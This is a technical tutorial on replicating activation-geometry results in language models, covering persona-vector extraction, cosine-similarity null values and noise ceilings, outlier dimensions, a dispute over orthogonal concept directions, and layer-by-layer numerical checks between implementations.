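# Replicating activation-geometry results in language models: seed variance, implementation choices and when a discrepancy is real

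## How a direction is extracted and compared

Activation geometry is the study of how directions inside a language model relate to one another. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and many concepts, including character traits such as sycophancy, correspond approximately to directions in the space of those lists. Researchers extract two directions, compute their cosine similarity (1 for the same orientation, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite orientations) and use it to draw conclusions about the model. Anyone who repeats the measurement is likely to get a somewhat different number. The difference may come from chance, a detail of the code or a mistake in one of the measurements, and to tell which, one first needs to know how the number is computed.

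### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each activation has 4,096 entries.

Most researchers read activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write one layer as two additions:

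h′ = h + attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each token separately. The equations leave out a normalisation step. The stream at layer 20 therefore holds the sum of everything the earlier layers added. Each layer adds to the stream twice, so "layer 20" can mean the vector before the first addition, between the two, or after the second.

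A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to represent a concept, trait or feature. Only the vector's orientation matters, so doubling every entry leaves the direction unchanged.

### One measurement from start to finish

In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions that stand for traits such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to make up facts. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes an automated pipeline that needs only a trait and a plain-language description of it, and demonstrates the pipeline on two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The example used here is the evil vector in the Qwen model.

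A separate, stronger language model first writes the materials for the pipeline. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which reused the pipeline for the Big Five personality traits, lists these materials as five pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), forty questions and a scoring rubric. In each pair, one prompt instructs the model under study to answer with malice and the other to answer ethically and with care for people. Half of the questions are used for extraction and the other half for validation.

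Next, the model under study answers the twenty extraction questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. The model may refuse to act evil or may produce nonsense, so a judge, usually another language model, scores each response from 0 to 100. *Persona Matters* (2026), which follows the same procedure, keeps a response only if it scores at least 50 for both the intended trait and coherence.

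For each remaining response, the code records the residual-stream activation of every response token at one layer and averages them, so that a reply of any length becomes a single vector. It then averages these vectors over the evil responses, does the same for the neutral responses, and subtracts:

v = mean(evil responses) − mean(neutral responses)

The direction is a difference-in-means vector, the mean activation on texts that show a concept minus the mean activation on texts that lack it. The subtraction cancels what the two sets share, such as the language and the topics of the questions, but keeps every difference between them, including unintended ones in the length or tone of the replies.

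Experimenters choose the layer with a test called steering. They add a multiple of v to the residual stream while the model generates text and measure how strongly the behaviour changes. According to Izawa and colleagues, the original work tested every fourth layer and chose layer 20 for most traits in Qwen and layer 16 in Llama.

The last step compares v with a second direction w, for instance the vector for sycophancy. Cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

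cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

For example, suppose that in three dimensions the evil responses average (3, 1, 2) and the neutral ones average (1, 0, 0). Their difference is v = (2, 1, 2). If w = (2, −2, 1), the dot product of v and w is 2×2 + 1×(−2) + 2×1 = 4. Each vector has length √9 = 3, so the cosine is 4/9, or about 0.44, an angle of about 64 degrees.

Suppose someone repeats the extraction with fresh responses and obtains v′ = (2, 2, 1). The two estimates of the evil direction agree well, with a cosine of 8/9, or 0.89. But v′ · w is only 4 − 4 + 1 = 1, so the cosine with sycophancy drops from 0.44 to 0.11. The drop is exaggerated because this example has only three dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, random errors mostly pull a cosine towards zero. Still, good agreement between runs on each direction does not guarantee the same agreement on the cosine between the two directions.

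Researchers also use the cosine to check a single vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the activation difference of each pair of responses with the averaged vector. Changing which positive response is paired with which negative one can change the mean of these cosines without changing the averaged vector, so two people can report different levels of agreement for identical vectors.

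### Probes and sparse autoencoders

Two other methods for finding directions are common in the literature. One is to train a probe, which is a linear classifier on activations h. Training finds weights w and an offset b such that w · h + b is positive for texts with the concept and negative for texts without it, and w is used as the direction. On the same data, w usually differs from the difference in means because a classifier can give less weight to dimensions in which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

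A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a trained dictionary that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Nearly all the coefficients f are zero for any given token. The dictionary directions d are the SAE's features, or latents, and researchers infer what each one represents from the texts that activate it. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE with 16,384 features, 256 of them active at a time, to interpret a direction in a reward model (a model that scores responses by how much people would prefer them).

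### Where chance enters and where people choose

| Step | Random draws | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts and questions | The wording that the prompt-writing model happens to produce; which questions go into the extraction half | Trait description, prompt-writing model, number of prompts and questions |
| Generating responses | Each token, unless the model always takes the likeliest one | Model version, chat template (the markup around each turn), temperature, length limit |
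| Filtering | The judge's scores, if the judge samples its output | Judge, rubric, cut-off |
| Reading activations | None by design | Layer, point within the layer, token positions, numerical precision |
| Forming the direction | Starting weights and data order, for a probe or SAE | Method, optimiser, regularisation, dictionary size |
| Comparing | None | The second direction; whether to subtract a common mean first |

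Everything in the right-hand column is an implementation choice, meaning something that the code or the recipe fixes. Reasonable people differ widely on token position, for example. *Persona Matters* computes three versions of each vector: from the average over the prompt, the average over the response and the last prompt token. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, read only the final input token. For models that reason at length before answering, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only over the tokens after the reasoning. A paper may call the result a persona vector in any of these cases.

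Some choices change the result substantially. Eldagla and colleagues found that their concept directions depended on which model wrote the contrasting texts, and that this effect was larger than the alignments they were trying to measure. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computed an axis running from role-playing to a model's default assistant character in two ways, as a difference of means and as the main direction of variation among hundreds of role vectors. At the middle layer, the two versions had a cosine above 0.71 in each of three models. They can be treated as the same axis for many purposes, but a replicator who used the other definition would notice a difference.

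The random draws fall into three groups, each with its own kind of seed. A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so the same seed and software give the same draws.

The sampling seed determines which data are drawn for the extraction, including the responses that the model generates. *CircuitSteer* (2026) built steering vectors from SAE features twice for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with a new draw of contrasting examples from fixed pools each time. The average cosine between the two sets of vectors was 0.90 for toxicity and 0.97 for sycophancy.

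The fitting seed sets the starting weights of a probe or SAE and the order of its training data. A difference in means has no fitting seed because the data fully determine it. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) trained five SAEs on one small model with the same stories in the same batches and changed only the starting weights, so any disagreement between the SAEs comes from those weights.

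Changing the training seed means training the language model itself again from scratch, which takes a lot of compute, so studies of it rely on small models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70m. Their coordinate systems differ by a rotation, so a direct cosine between directions from two copies means little unless the rotation is corrected for.

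Published code often uses one seed to control several sources of randomness. When a paper reports results over "three seeds", the seeds may have changed the data, the fit or both, and the reported spread covers only what they changed.

### Three kinds of repetition

A reproduction reruns the authors' own code on the same model and data. It tests whether the published number follows from the published materials, but it also repeats any bug in the code. Eldagla and colleagues could not reach the published accuracies of LoRe, an earlier method for fitting reward models to individual users. Through correspondence with LoRe's authors, they traced the higher figures to a bug in the released preprocessing. Someone who had rerun that preprocessing might well have confirmed the figures.

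A reimplementation means new code for the same model and recipe. It tests whether the written description is sufficient and whether the result holds when details missing from the description are implemented differently. If it fails, either the original work or the reimplementation may be at fault. A new-model replication applies the recipe to another model and tests how general the finding is. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed persona vectors through the training of OLMo-3-7B, then repeated the work on Apertus-8B, which has a different data mix, tokenizer and training recipe. On both models, vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished model. A decline in one form of sycophancy appeared in OLMo but not in Apertus, which limits the finding's scope but gives no reason to doubt the OLMo measurement.

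The wider machine-learning literature uses other terms for these activities, and uses them inconsistently. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) calls work "robust" if it holds up under new code on the same data and "replicable" if it holds up on different data. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (2024) uses "replicability" for another team writing its own code, with or without new data. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-Driven Research* (2023) distinguishes three degrees: the same implementation on the same data, a new implementation on the same data, and a new implementation on different data. All three schemes vary the code and the data. In activation geometry, the trained model is the object of study, so replication on a new model needs its own category because changing the model changes the question more than new data would.

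Running a replication more than once helps show whether a discrepancy is due to chance. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated evaluator that checked an AI agent's analysis of a model's internal circuit. The agent had reported a correlation of 0.66, and the evaluator got 0.72. The discrepancy appeared in all three evaluation runs, so chance variation in the evaluator's runs is unlikely to explain it.

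### What hangs on the number

A gap of 0.1 or 0.2 in a cosine matters because many conclusions about models rest directly on the value, including the common one that two traits are related. Feng and colleagues found strongly negative cosines between opposite personality traits and a positive one between nervous and careless, which they attribute to texts that mention anxiety and inattention together. Nghiem and colleagues extracted seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Cosines were positive among the desirable traits and among the undesirable ones, but ranged from −0.20 to −0.45 between the two groups. A shift of 0.2 could bring the weakest of these negative cosines to zero.

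Cosines also support the conclusion that two models share a feature. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once, and ranks its features by their cosine with persona vectors. A feature for theatrical prose ranks in the top ten for both the evil and the hallucinating persona, and the paper suggests it may be a shared role-playing feature. All the cosines in that ranking are below 0.4, so modest changes could reorder it.

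Other studies test whether training moved a model along a direction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared persona vectors from successive checkpoints with the vector from the final checkpoint and found that the cosine rose from about 0.3. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) shows that sampling noise keeps the cosine below 1 even between two independent estimates of an unchanged direction, so noise accounts for part of any shortfall.

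*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) finetunes Qwen3-8B-Base separately on 24 traits and defines each trait's direction as the mean shift in layer-31 activations over 50 neutral prompts. All 276 pairwise cosines are positive, from 0.09 to 0.84, even for traits that are opposite in behaviour, so the raw cosines would be misleading on their own. The main reason is a drift that all the finetuned models share. It accounts for about 52% of each direction's length and would by itself give two otherwise unrelated directions a cosine near 0.27 (0.52 squared). Someone replicating the work who removed this drift before comparing directions would get quite different cosines from the same 24 models, even if neither side had made a mistake.

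## What value to expect from chance and from noise

A cosine is hard to interpret without two reference points, as the shared drift in the 24 finetuned models shows. The null value is the cosine that the same procedure gives when the claimed relation is absent. The ceiling is the cosine that noisy estimates would give even if the two true directions were identical. Both depend on the model, the recipe and the amount of data, and a replicator can work them out before comparing a cosine with a published figure.

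### Random directions

The simplest null value is the cosine between two random directions. Let u and v be unit vectors in d dimensions, with every orientation equally likely. Rotating the coordinate system changes no angles, so suppose u points along the first axis. The cosine is then v₁, the first entry of v. The squares of v's entries add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. Since v₁ is positive as often as negative, the cosine has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d.

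In Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, the cosine similarity between two random vectors has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) does the same calculation for text embeddings with 384 entries and gets 0.051, about 2.9 degrees either side of a right angle. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the exact distribution, which is close to a bell curve. More than 99.7% of random pairs therefore lie within three standard deviations of zero, which is within 0.047 for Llama-3.1-8B.

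This null helps interpret small cosines. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (Gangloff, 2026) compared difference-in-means vectors for mathematical concepts with the direction that most strongly makes a model write the concept's name. In a 7-billion-parameter model, unrelated directions have cosines of about ±0.017. The mathematical concepts had a median of 0.02, hardly more than chance. The average for 48 emotions was 0.06, which is small but well above this null for an average over so many concepts.

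Real activations do not spread evenly over all orientations, however, and this widens the null. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total variance along each independent axis, the standard deviation of the cosine between two random centred activations is approximately

√(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

With d equal shares, this is again 1/√d. With one large share, the standard deviation cannot fall much below p₁, however many dimensions there are. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest single dimension held about 9% of the variance on average, with a range of 1% to 17% across models. At 9%, the standard deviation is at least 0.09, nearly six times the textbook value, so a cosine of 0.1 between two unrelated vectors is unremarkable.

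A null value measured on one model also doesn't carry over to another. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B reach about 8,000, while those in Llama-3-8B peak at 30 to 40. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two axes can hold 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while in models without them that share is spread over hundreds of axes.

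### A shared mean

So far the vectors have had an average of zero. Raw activations do not. Write each one as m + x, where m is the mean over many texts and x is the part that varies. For two unrelated texts the varying parts contribute nothing to the dot product on average, so

expected cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖x‖²)

If the squared length of the mean activation m is nine times that of the part that varies between texts, activations from unrelated texts have a cosine of about 0.9. Subtracting m from every activation (centring) brings the cosine back to about zero.

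A difference-in-means vector needs no such correction for m because the subtraction already cancels it. But if one model wrote all the concept texts and the neutral texts come from Wikipedia, every concept vector will include the difference between the two kinds of prose. Gangloff therefore subtracts the average over all 201 concepts in the study instead of a separate baseline, and reports that this removes a large component shared by vectors built on the same baseline corpus.

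Centring a set of directions on their own average has a side effect. Suppose k vectors of length 1 add up to zero and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of their sum is k + k(k − 1)c, and since it must be zero,

c = −1/(k − 1)

If three vectors have equal length after their mean is subtracted, they sit 120 degrees apart, with pairwise cosines of −0.5. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* uses this value as the baseline for its residual vectors. The cosine expected by chance is −0.17 for seven centred trait directions and −0.005 for 201 centred concepts. If someone centres a handful of directions and finds that they all "oppose" one another, the centring alone may explain the result.

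### Outlier dimensions

A single large coordinate shared by two vectors can inflate their cosine similarity as much as a shared mean can. Suppose two unrelated vectors have 4,096 coordinates of variance 1, and both gain an extra coordinate equal to 100. The extra coordinate contributes 10,000 to the dot product, and the rest contribute about zero. Each squared length is about 4,096 + 10,000 = 14,096. The cosine is therefore about 10,000/14,096, or 0.71, even though the other 4,096 coordinates are unrelated.

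Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found a similar effect in trained models. They split the cosine into one term per dimension, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 supplied at least 99% of the average cosine. Deleting one dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer changed the similarities between tokens so much that the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the old ones. The dimensions that contributed most to the cosine were not the ones that most affected the models' predictions. To correct for this, Timkey and van Schijndel proposed standardising each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

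Larger and newer models also have a handful of coordinates with extremely large values. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them, at hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, in every model that researchers have examined so far, though it also cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose makers avoided the usual outliers by changing the optimiser. The large values concentrate at a single token position, so *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found cosines near 1.000 even for random word pairs until it excluded the first token from the average.

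Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that outliers do not always cancel in a difference of means, even though they barely change from one input to the next. They extracted a direction for negation separately in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese, using 150 pairs of sentences per language that differed only in a word like "not". They compared the four directions within each of six models, then set the largest coordinate to zero and compared them again.

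| Model | Largest coordinate's share of squared length | Mean cosine, raw | Mean cosine, coordinate zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.2–52.7% | 0.540 | 0.642 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 85.5–92.6% | 0.960 | 0.643 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.9–93.2% | 0.965 | 0.673 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.1–3.8% | 0.679 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0–1.3% | 0.667 | 0.668 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.1–1.9% | 0.658 | 0.657 |

If one coordinate holds a share ρ of the squared length of both vectors, with the same sign, and the remaining coordinates have cosine c, the cosine between the full vectors is ρ + (1 − ρ)c. For Gemma-3-4B, ρ is about 0.89 and c is 0.643, which gives 0.96. In Gemma-3-1B, the coordinate is large in some languages and negligible in others, so the raw cosine between their directions is too low.

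Zeroing the coordinate changed the rate at which steering flipped a sentence's polarity by less than one percentage point on average, so 0.64 better describes how far the four languages agree on negation. Two people who differ only on this step would report 0.96 and 0.64 for Gemma-3-4B but the same number for Llama, so testing the code on Llama would not expose the difference. Printing the largest coordinate's share of each direction's squared length takes one line of code and reveals the problem.

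Even after these corrections, a cosine near its null value does not rule out a relation that a linear probe could find. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 30 characters and tried to identify the character from the activations. On AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a linear probe scored 0.73 to 0.97 depending on the model, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using cosine scored 0.56 to 0.77. The gap remained after centring and after removing the highest-variance directions, but it narrowed when they kept only ten directions taken from the probe.

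### The ceiling that noise sets

Every estimated direction a is a sum s + e, where s is the difference that unlimited data would give and e is sampling error. S is the squared length of s, and N is the expected squared length of e. If the error is independent of s, its dot product with s is zero on average, so ‖a‖² ≈ S + N.

Now repeat the procedure with fresh data to get a′ = s + e′. The dot product of a and a′ is about S, because only the common part s contributes. The expected cosine between the two estimates, which is the direction's reliability, is

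r = S / (S + N)

The same steps for two different directions A and B, whose true cosine is c, give

observed cosine ≈ c × √(r_A × r_B)

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the corresponding rule for correlations, where statisticians call the effect attenuation. The rule assumes that the errors are independent of the signals and of each other. Setting c = 1 gives the ceiling, √(r_A × r_B). If one of the two directions has no sampling error, as with a feature from a published SAE, the ceiling is √r, where r is the other direction's reliability.

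Nobody needs a second full data set to estimate r. Split the texts at random into halves, extract the direction from each and take the cosine h between them. With half the data, the error's squared length doubles, so h = S/(S + 2N). Solving for N/S and substituting gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

r = 2h / (1 + h)

The result from a single split depends partly on how the data happened to be divided. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026), a neuroscience study, describes the usual practice of applying the formula to many random splits and averaging the results. The halves must also be independent. If both contain answers to the same twenty questions, they share any error due to the choice of questions, and h comes out too high.

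Suppose two directions have a true cosine of 0.60 and each has a split-half cosine of 0.80. Then r = 1.6/1.8 = 0.89 for both, and the expected reading is 0.60 × 0.89 = 0.53. With other amounts of data the same two directions give other readings:

| Data, relative to the full sample | Reliability of each direction | Expected reading |
|---|---|---|
| Four times | 0.97 | 0.58 |
| Same | 0.89 | 0.53 |
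| Half | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| A quarter | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| An eighth | 0.50 | 0.30 |

One lab using 200 responses and another using 50 can therefore report 0.53 and 0.40 without either making a mistake. The discrepancy disappears once each lab divides its value by its own ceiling.

The table assumes that the error's squared length is inversely proportional to the number of texts. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves this for a difference in means when the number of neutral examples grows and the concept examples stay fixed. In practice both sets are samples, so adding only neutral texts does not reduce the error in the concept average, and the reliability levels off below 1.

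A common mistake when dividing by the ceiling is to use h instead of r. In the example, 0.53/0.80 gives 0.67 instead of the correct 0.60. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) uses uncorrected half-sample reliabilities to judge measurements on attention heads, so it treats its adjusted values only as a diagnostic. The correction can also fail when reliability is low. *Measured or Real?* (2026) simulated it for measurements with a true reliability of 0.2, estimated from 50 units with three repeats each. In a sizable share of these runs, the product of the two estimated reliabilities was zero or negative, so the formula gave no usable answer. The Spearman–Brown step can fail as well when comparing whole sets of activations instead of two vectors. For that case, *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) shows that extra data can raise reliability faster than the formula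 predicts if the noise lies in directions where the signal is weak.

The ceiling matters most for claims that two things are unrelated. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measured how irrelevant context changes eight models' accuracy on individual questions and found almost no correlation between models. On one of its benchmarks, the corrected reliabilities were at least 0.75, so noise cannot explain the missing correlation. If they had been 0.1, the same near-zero correlation would have been uninformative. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* does not count a small correlation as evidence that an association is absent when the uncorrected reliability is below 0.3.

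### Two vectors with the same baseline

The attenuation formula fails when the two directions share data, and they often do. To save work, an experimenter may collect one set of neutral texts and subtract its mean from the mean for every trait:

a = mean(evil) − mean(neutral)

b = mean(sycophantic) − mean(neutral)

In the worst case, the three sets of texts do not differ at all, and every mean is the same vector plus an independent error with squared length V. Vectors a and b both subtract the neutral mean, so its error adds V to their dot product. The errors in the evil and sycophantic means are independent and add nothing on average. Each vector contains two errors, so its squared length is 2V. Noise alone therefore gives an expected cosine of V/2V = 0.5.

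The figure of 0.5 holds for equal sample sizes. With n texts per trait and n₀ neutral texts, it becomes n/(n + n₀), which is 0.09 when the neutral set is ten times as large as each trait set and 0.91 when it is a tenth as large.

When the traits do have real directions, the effect shrinks as reliability improves. For equal sample sizes and equal reliabilities,

observed cosine ≈ r × c + (1 − r)/2

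The first term is the attenuation described earlier, and the second is the contribution of the shared baseline. For the earlier example, with a true cosine of 0.60, the measured cosine is 0.59 at r = 0.89 and 0.57 with a quarter of the data, at r = 0.67. The two errors nearly cancel, so the measurement happens to look stable and about right. But a true cosine of −0.30 is measured as −0.03 at r = 0.67, which hides a real opposition between two traits.

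A shared baseline inflates the reliability estimate too. If someone splits the trait texts into halves but subtracts the same neutral mean from both, even a trait with no direction appears partly reliable. At equal sample sizes, halving the trait texts doubles their error from V to 2V while the shared neutral error stays at V, so h = V/3V = 0.33. The Spearman–Brown formula turns this into a reliability of 0.5. Giving each vector its own neutral texts fixes both problems. More data also shrinks the part of the effect that comes from sampling error. But if the neutral texts differ systematically from all the trait texts, such as in length or source, the resulting similarity remains however many texts are used.

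### A disputed case: right angles between word categories

The best-known argument about null values in this field concerns right angles. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe et al., 2024) examines how the unembedding vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" should relate. A model has one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary, and scores how likely the token is to come next by taking the dot product of that vector with the final activation.

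The argument starts from the premise that adding a clean "animal" direction to an activation should make animal words more likely without favouring birds over mammals. This requires every animal word to have the same dot product with the direction. Moving from a mammal word to a bird word then leaves the dot product unchanged, so the difference between "bird" and "mammal" is at right angles to "animal". By a similar argument, "animal" is at right angles to "mammal" minus "animal", the part of "mammal" that is specific to mammals. A set of categories such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish forms a polytope, a solid with one corner per category.

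The theorem holds only when angles are measured in a particular way. To measure them this way, Park and colleagues whitened the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting their mean and rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. They then estimated vectors in Gemma-2B for 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. The cosines between each parent vector and its child-minus-parent vector were close to zero, as predicted. Llama-3-8B gave similar results.

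Golechha and colleagues objected, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, that the results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. They ran the published code on categories of arbitrary words, such as toasters and penguins, and on a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Right angles and polytopes appeared in both cases. They also found that words for joy were unrelated to the direction for sadness, although one might expect them to point the opposite way.

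Their proof begins with an idealised vocabulary that has no more tokens than the space has dimensions. Whitening can then make all the token vectors equally long and, apart from the small effect of centring, mutually orthogonal. Take any N tokens as a parent category and any n of those as its child, and represent each category by the average of its tokens, each of length 1. The parent's squared length is N terms of 1/N², or 1/N. In the dot product of child and parent, the n common tokens each contribute 1/n × 1/N, which also adds up to 1/N. Therefore

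parent · (child − parent) = 1/N − 1/N = 0

whatever the words mean. Any two children have the same dot product with the parent, so their difference is at right angles to it as well. Gemma-2B has 256,000 tokens in only 2,048 dimensions, and whitening cannot make them all orthogonal. But random vectors in that space have cosines of about 0.022, so the relations still hold approximately. As for polytopes, four points that do not lie in one plane always form a tetrahedron, and in a space with far more dimensions than points it is very unlikely that any other vector falls inside.

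Park and colleagues responded with control experiments in a later version of their paper. In one, they replaced the true parent with a random category and found cosines far from zero, which they took as evidence that high dimension alone does not produce right angles. This control is weak because the random vector r appears with opposite signs in the two vectors being compared, child − r and r. If r is unrelated to the child and equally long, that alone makes the cosine −0.71.

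The second control is more informative. They shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, so that "animal" and "mammal" became arbitrary sets, with one still inside the other. The right angles remained. An appendix to the paper derives them from set inclusion alone, by essentially the calculation above, so the two sides agree on this point. Then they estimated each category from a separate random 70% of its words, so that the parent's sample no longer contained all of the child's words. The cosines stayed near zero with the real unembeddings but moved to about −0.2 with the shuffled ones.

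The arithmetic predicts that value. The parent is now an average of 0.7N tokens and has squared length 1.43/N, while its dot product with the child still averages 1/N. Subtracting the squared length from the dot product gives −0.43/N, which corresponds to a cosine of −0.19 if the child has a third of the parent's words. The null value in this version of the experiment is therefore about −0.2, and a measured cosine of zero is far from it.

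The result rules out the claim that real categories behave exactly like arbitrary ones, but it gives less support to the theorem itself. The −0.2 comes from sampling noise in the parent vector. This noise is largely absent from real categories because their words have something in common, which makes the estimate reliable. If a parent is the average of its children, the child-minus-parent differences must cancel overall in any data, so only the small size of the individual cosines needs explaining. The right angles also disappeared when Park and colleagues centred the vectors without whitening them, which fits both their theory and the objection. They replied that joy and sadness need not be opposites, because some contexts make both words likely.

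The dispute also has practical consequences for anyone working with residual-stream directions. Park and colleagues note that their whitening applies only to the final layer, and they leave the geometry of earlier layers as an open problem. Gangloff applied their estimator to mathematical structures and did not find orthogonality. The names of these structures span several tokens, and their vectors come from whole texts.

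## Checking that both sides compute the same activations

These expected values help only if both sides compute the same activations from the same text. Before extracting any direction, a replicator can check this by running one fixed text through both code bases and comparing the activations layer by layer to find where they first differ. If the original code isn't available, the replicator can use the model's implementation in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, as the reference. The check takes little time and separates errors in the computation from differences in prompts, sampling and data.

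### Finding the first difference

TransformerLens is an open-source library for reading and editing activations. Its guide *Debugging Numerical Divergence* gives an order in which to search for the source of a mismatch. The developers wrote it to compare their code with Hugging Face's, but the method suits any two implementations. Both sides should run in fp32 (32-bit numbers) with dropout, the random zeroing of activations during training, switched off. They should also use "eager" attention, the plain implementation, because faster versions can hide bugs.

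The token IDs must match before anything else can. The guide then recommends testing a single token, then a text of five to ten tokens, then a longer one. Most bugs show up with one token. But a single token can attend only to itself, with a weight of exactly 1, so mistakes in position encoding or attention scores don't show up until the text is longer.

The comparison starts at the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, and continues through the output of each layer. Later layers inherit any error, so only the first mismatch matters. Within that layer, the replicator compares the normalised input, the queries, keys and values (the three vectors that attention computes for each token), the attention output and the MLP output. The guide lists common causes by symptom:

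| Symptom | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Embeddings and first-layer outputs differ | Missing embedding scaling, which Gemma and T5 need |
| Queries, keys and values are close, but the final scores are off everywhere | Wrong base or scaling in the rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position |
| Queries, keys and values match, but the attention output drifts | Wrong number of key-value heads, or a wrong reshape |
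| Residual stream is off by a constant factor | Missing offset in the normalisation: some models store the scale minus 1 |
| Attention puts nearly all its weight on one token | Missing soft cap, a function that smoothly limits large attention scores |
| Final scores are flat or saturated at the extremes | Missing soft cap on the final scores |

Cosine similarity is a poor measure for this test because it ignores scale. Gemma-2-2B multiplies its embeddings by 48, the square root of their dimension, and code that omits this step produces embeddings whose cosine similarity to the correct ones is exactly 1. The relative error ‖a − b‖/‖a‖ would reveal the mistake.

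### Rounding error or bug

Two correct programs rarely agree to the last digit, because they may add the same numbers in a different order and round differently. In TransformerLens's comparisons, the largest absolute difference for one fp32 pass with eager attention is typically below 5×10⁻⁵, and a difference of 10⁻⁴ or more counts as suspicious. That threshold rises to 5×10⁻⁴ with PyTorch's faster attention and to 10⁻² in bf16, the 16-bit format in which most people run these models. The bf16 test would miss a bug that shifts activations by 0.005, so fp32 is better for this comparison even if the original paper used bf16.

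Such absolute limits do not suit models with very large activations. Activations in Qwen2.5-1.5B peak near 8,000, where neighbouring fp32 numbers are 0.0005 apart. A single rounding there exceeds the guide's limit, so relative error is again safer.

The guide also describes a test that needs no threshold, which is to rerun both programs in fp64 (64 bits per number). The relative spacing between numbers is about 1.2×10⁻⁷ in fp32 and 2.2×10⁻¹⁶ in fp64, so rounding error should shrink by a factor of about 500 million. If a gap of 3×10⁻⁴ falls to around 10⁻¹², it came from rounding. If it stays near 3×10⁻⁴, one of the programs has a bug.

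An intermediate result usually means that some step still runs in fp32, for instance because the normalisation code converts its input to that format. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 64 GB of memory in fp64, but an ordinary processor can run it on a single short text.

A difference in numerical precision can make the gap between the two sides' activations grow gradually with depth, while a sudden jump at one layer is more likely to be a bug. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compared TinyLlama-1.1B in two 16-bit formats, bf16 and fp16. The distance between the two sets of activations grew roughly linearly, from 0.002 at the start to 0.92 at the last layer.

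### Weight processing

Two programs can make identical predictions from different activations. For years, TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights on loading to make the model easier to analyse without changing its predictions. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* documents the changes, two of which matter most for cosines.

Folding LayerNorm changes the normalised activations. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which gives a vector n. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. The next weight matrix W and bias b act on the result, and folding moves γ and β into them:

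W(γn + β) + b = W′n + b′

Here W′ is W with each column multiplied by the matching entry of γ, and b′ = Wβ + b. The residual stream stays the same, but code that records the normalised activation will return n instead of γn + β. For example, n₁ = (1, −1, 1, −1) and n₂ = (1, −1, −1, 1) have a cosine of 0. With γ = (2, 1, 1, 1) and no offset, the unfolded vectors are (2, −1, 1, −1) and (2, −1, −1, 1), and their cosine is 3/7, or about 0.43.

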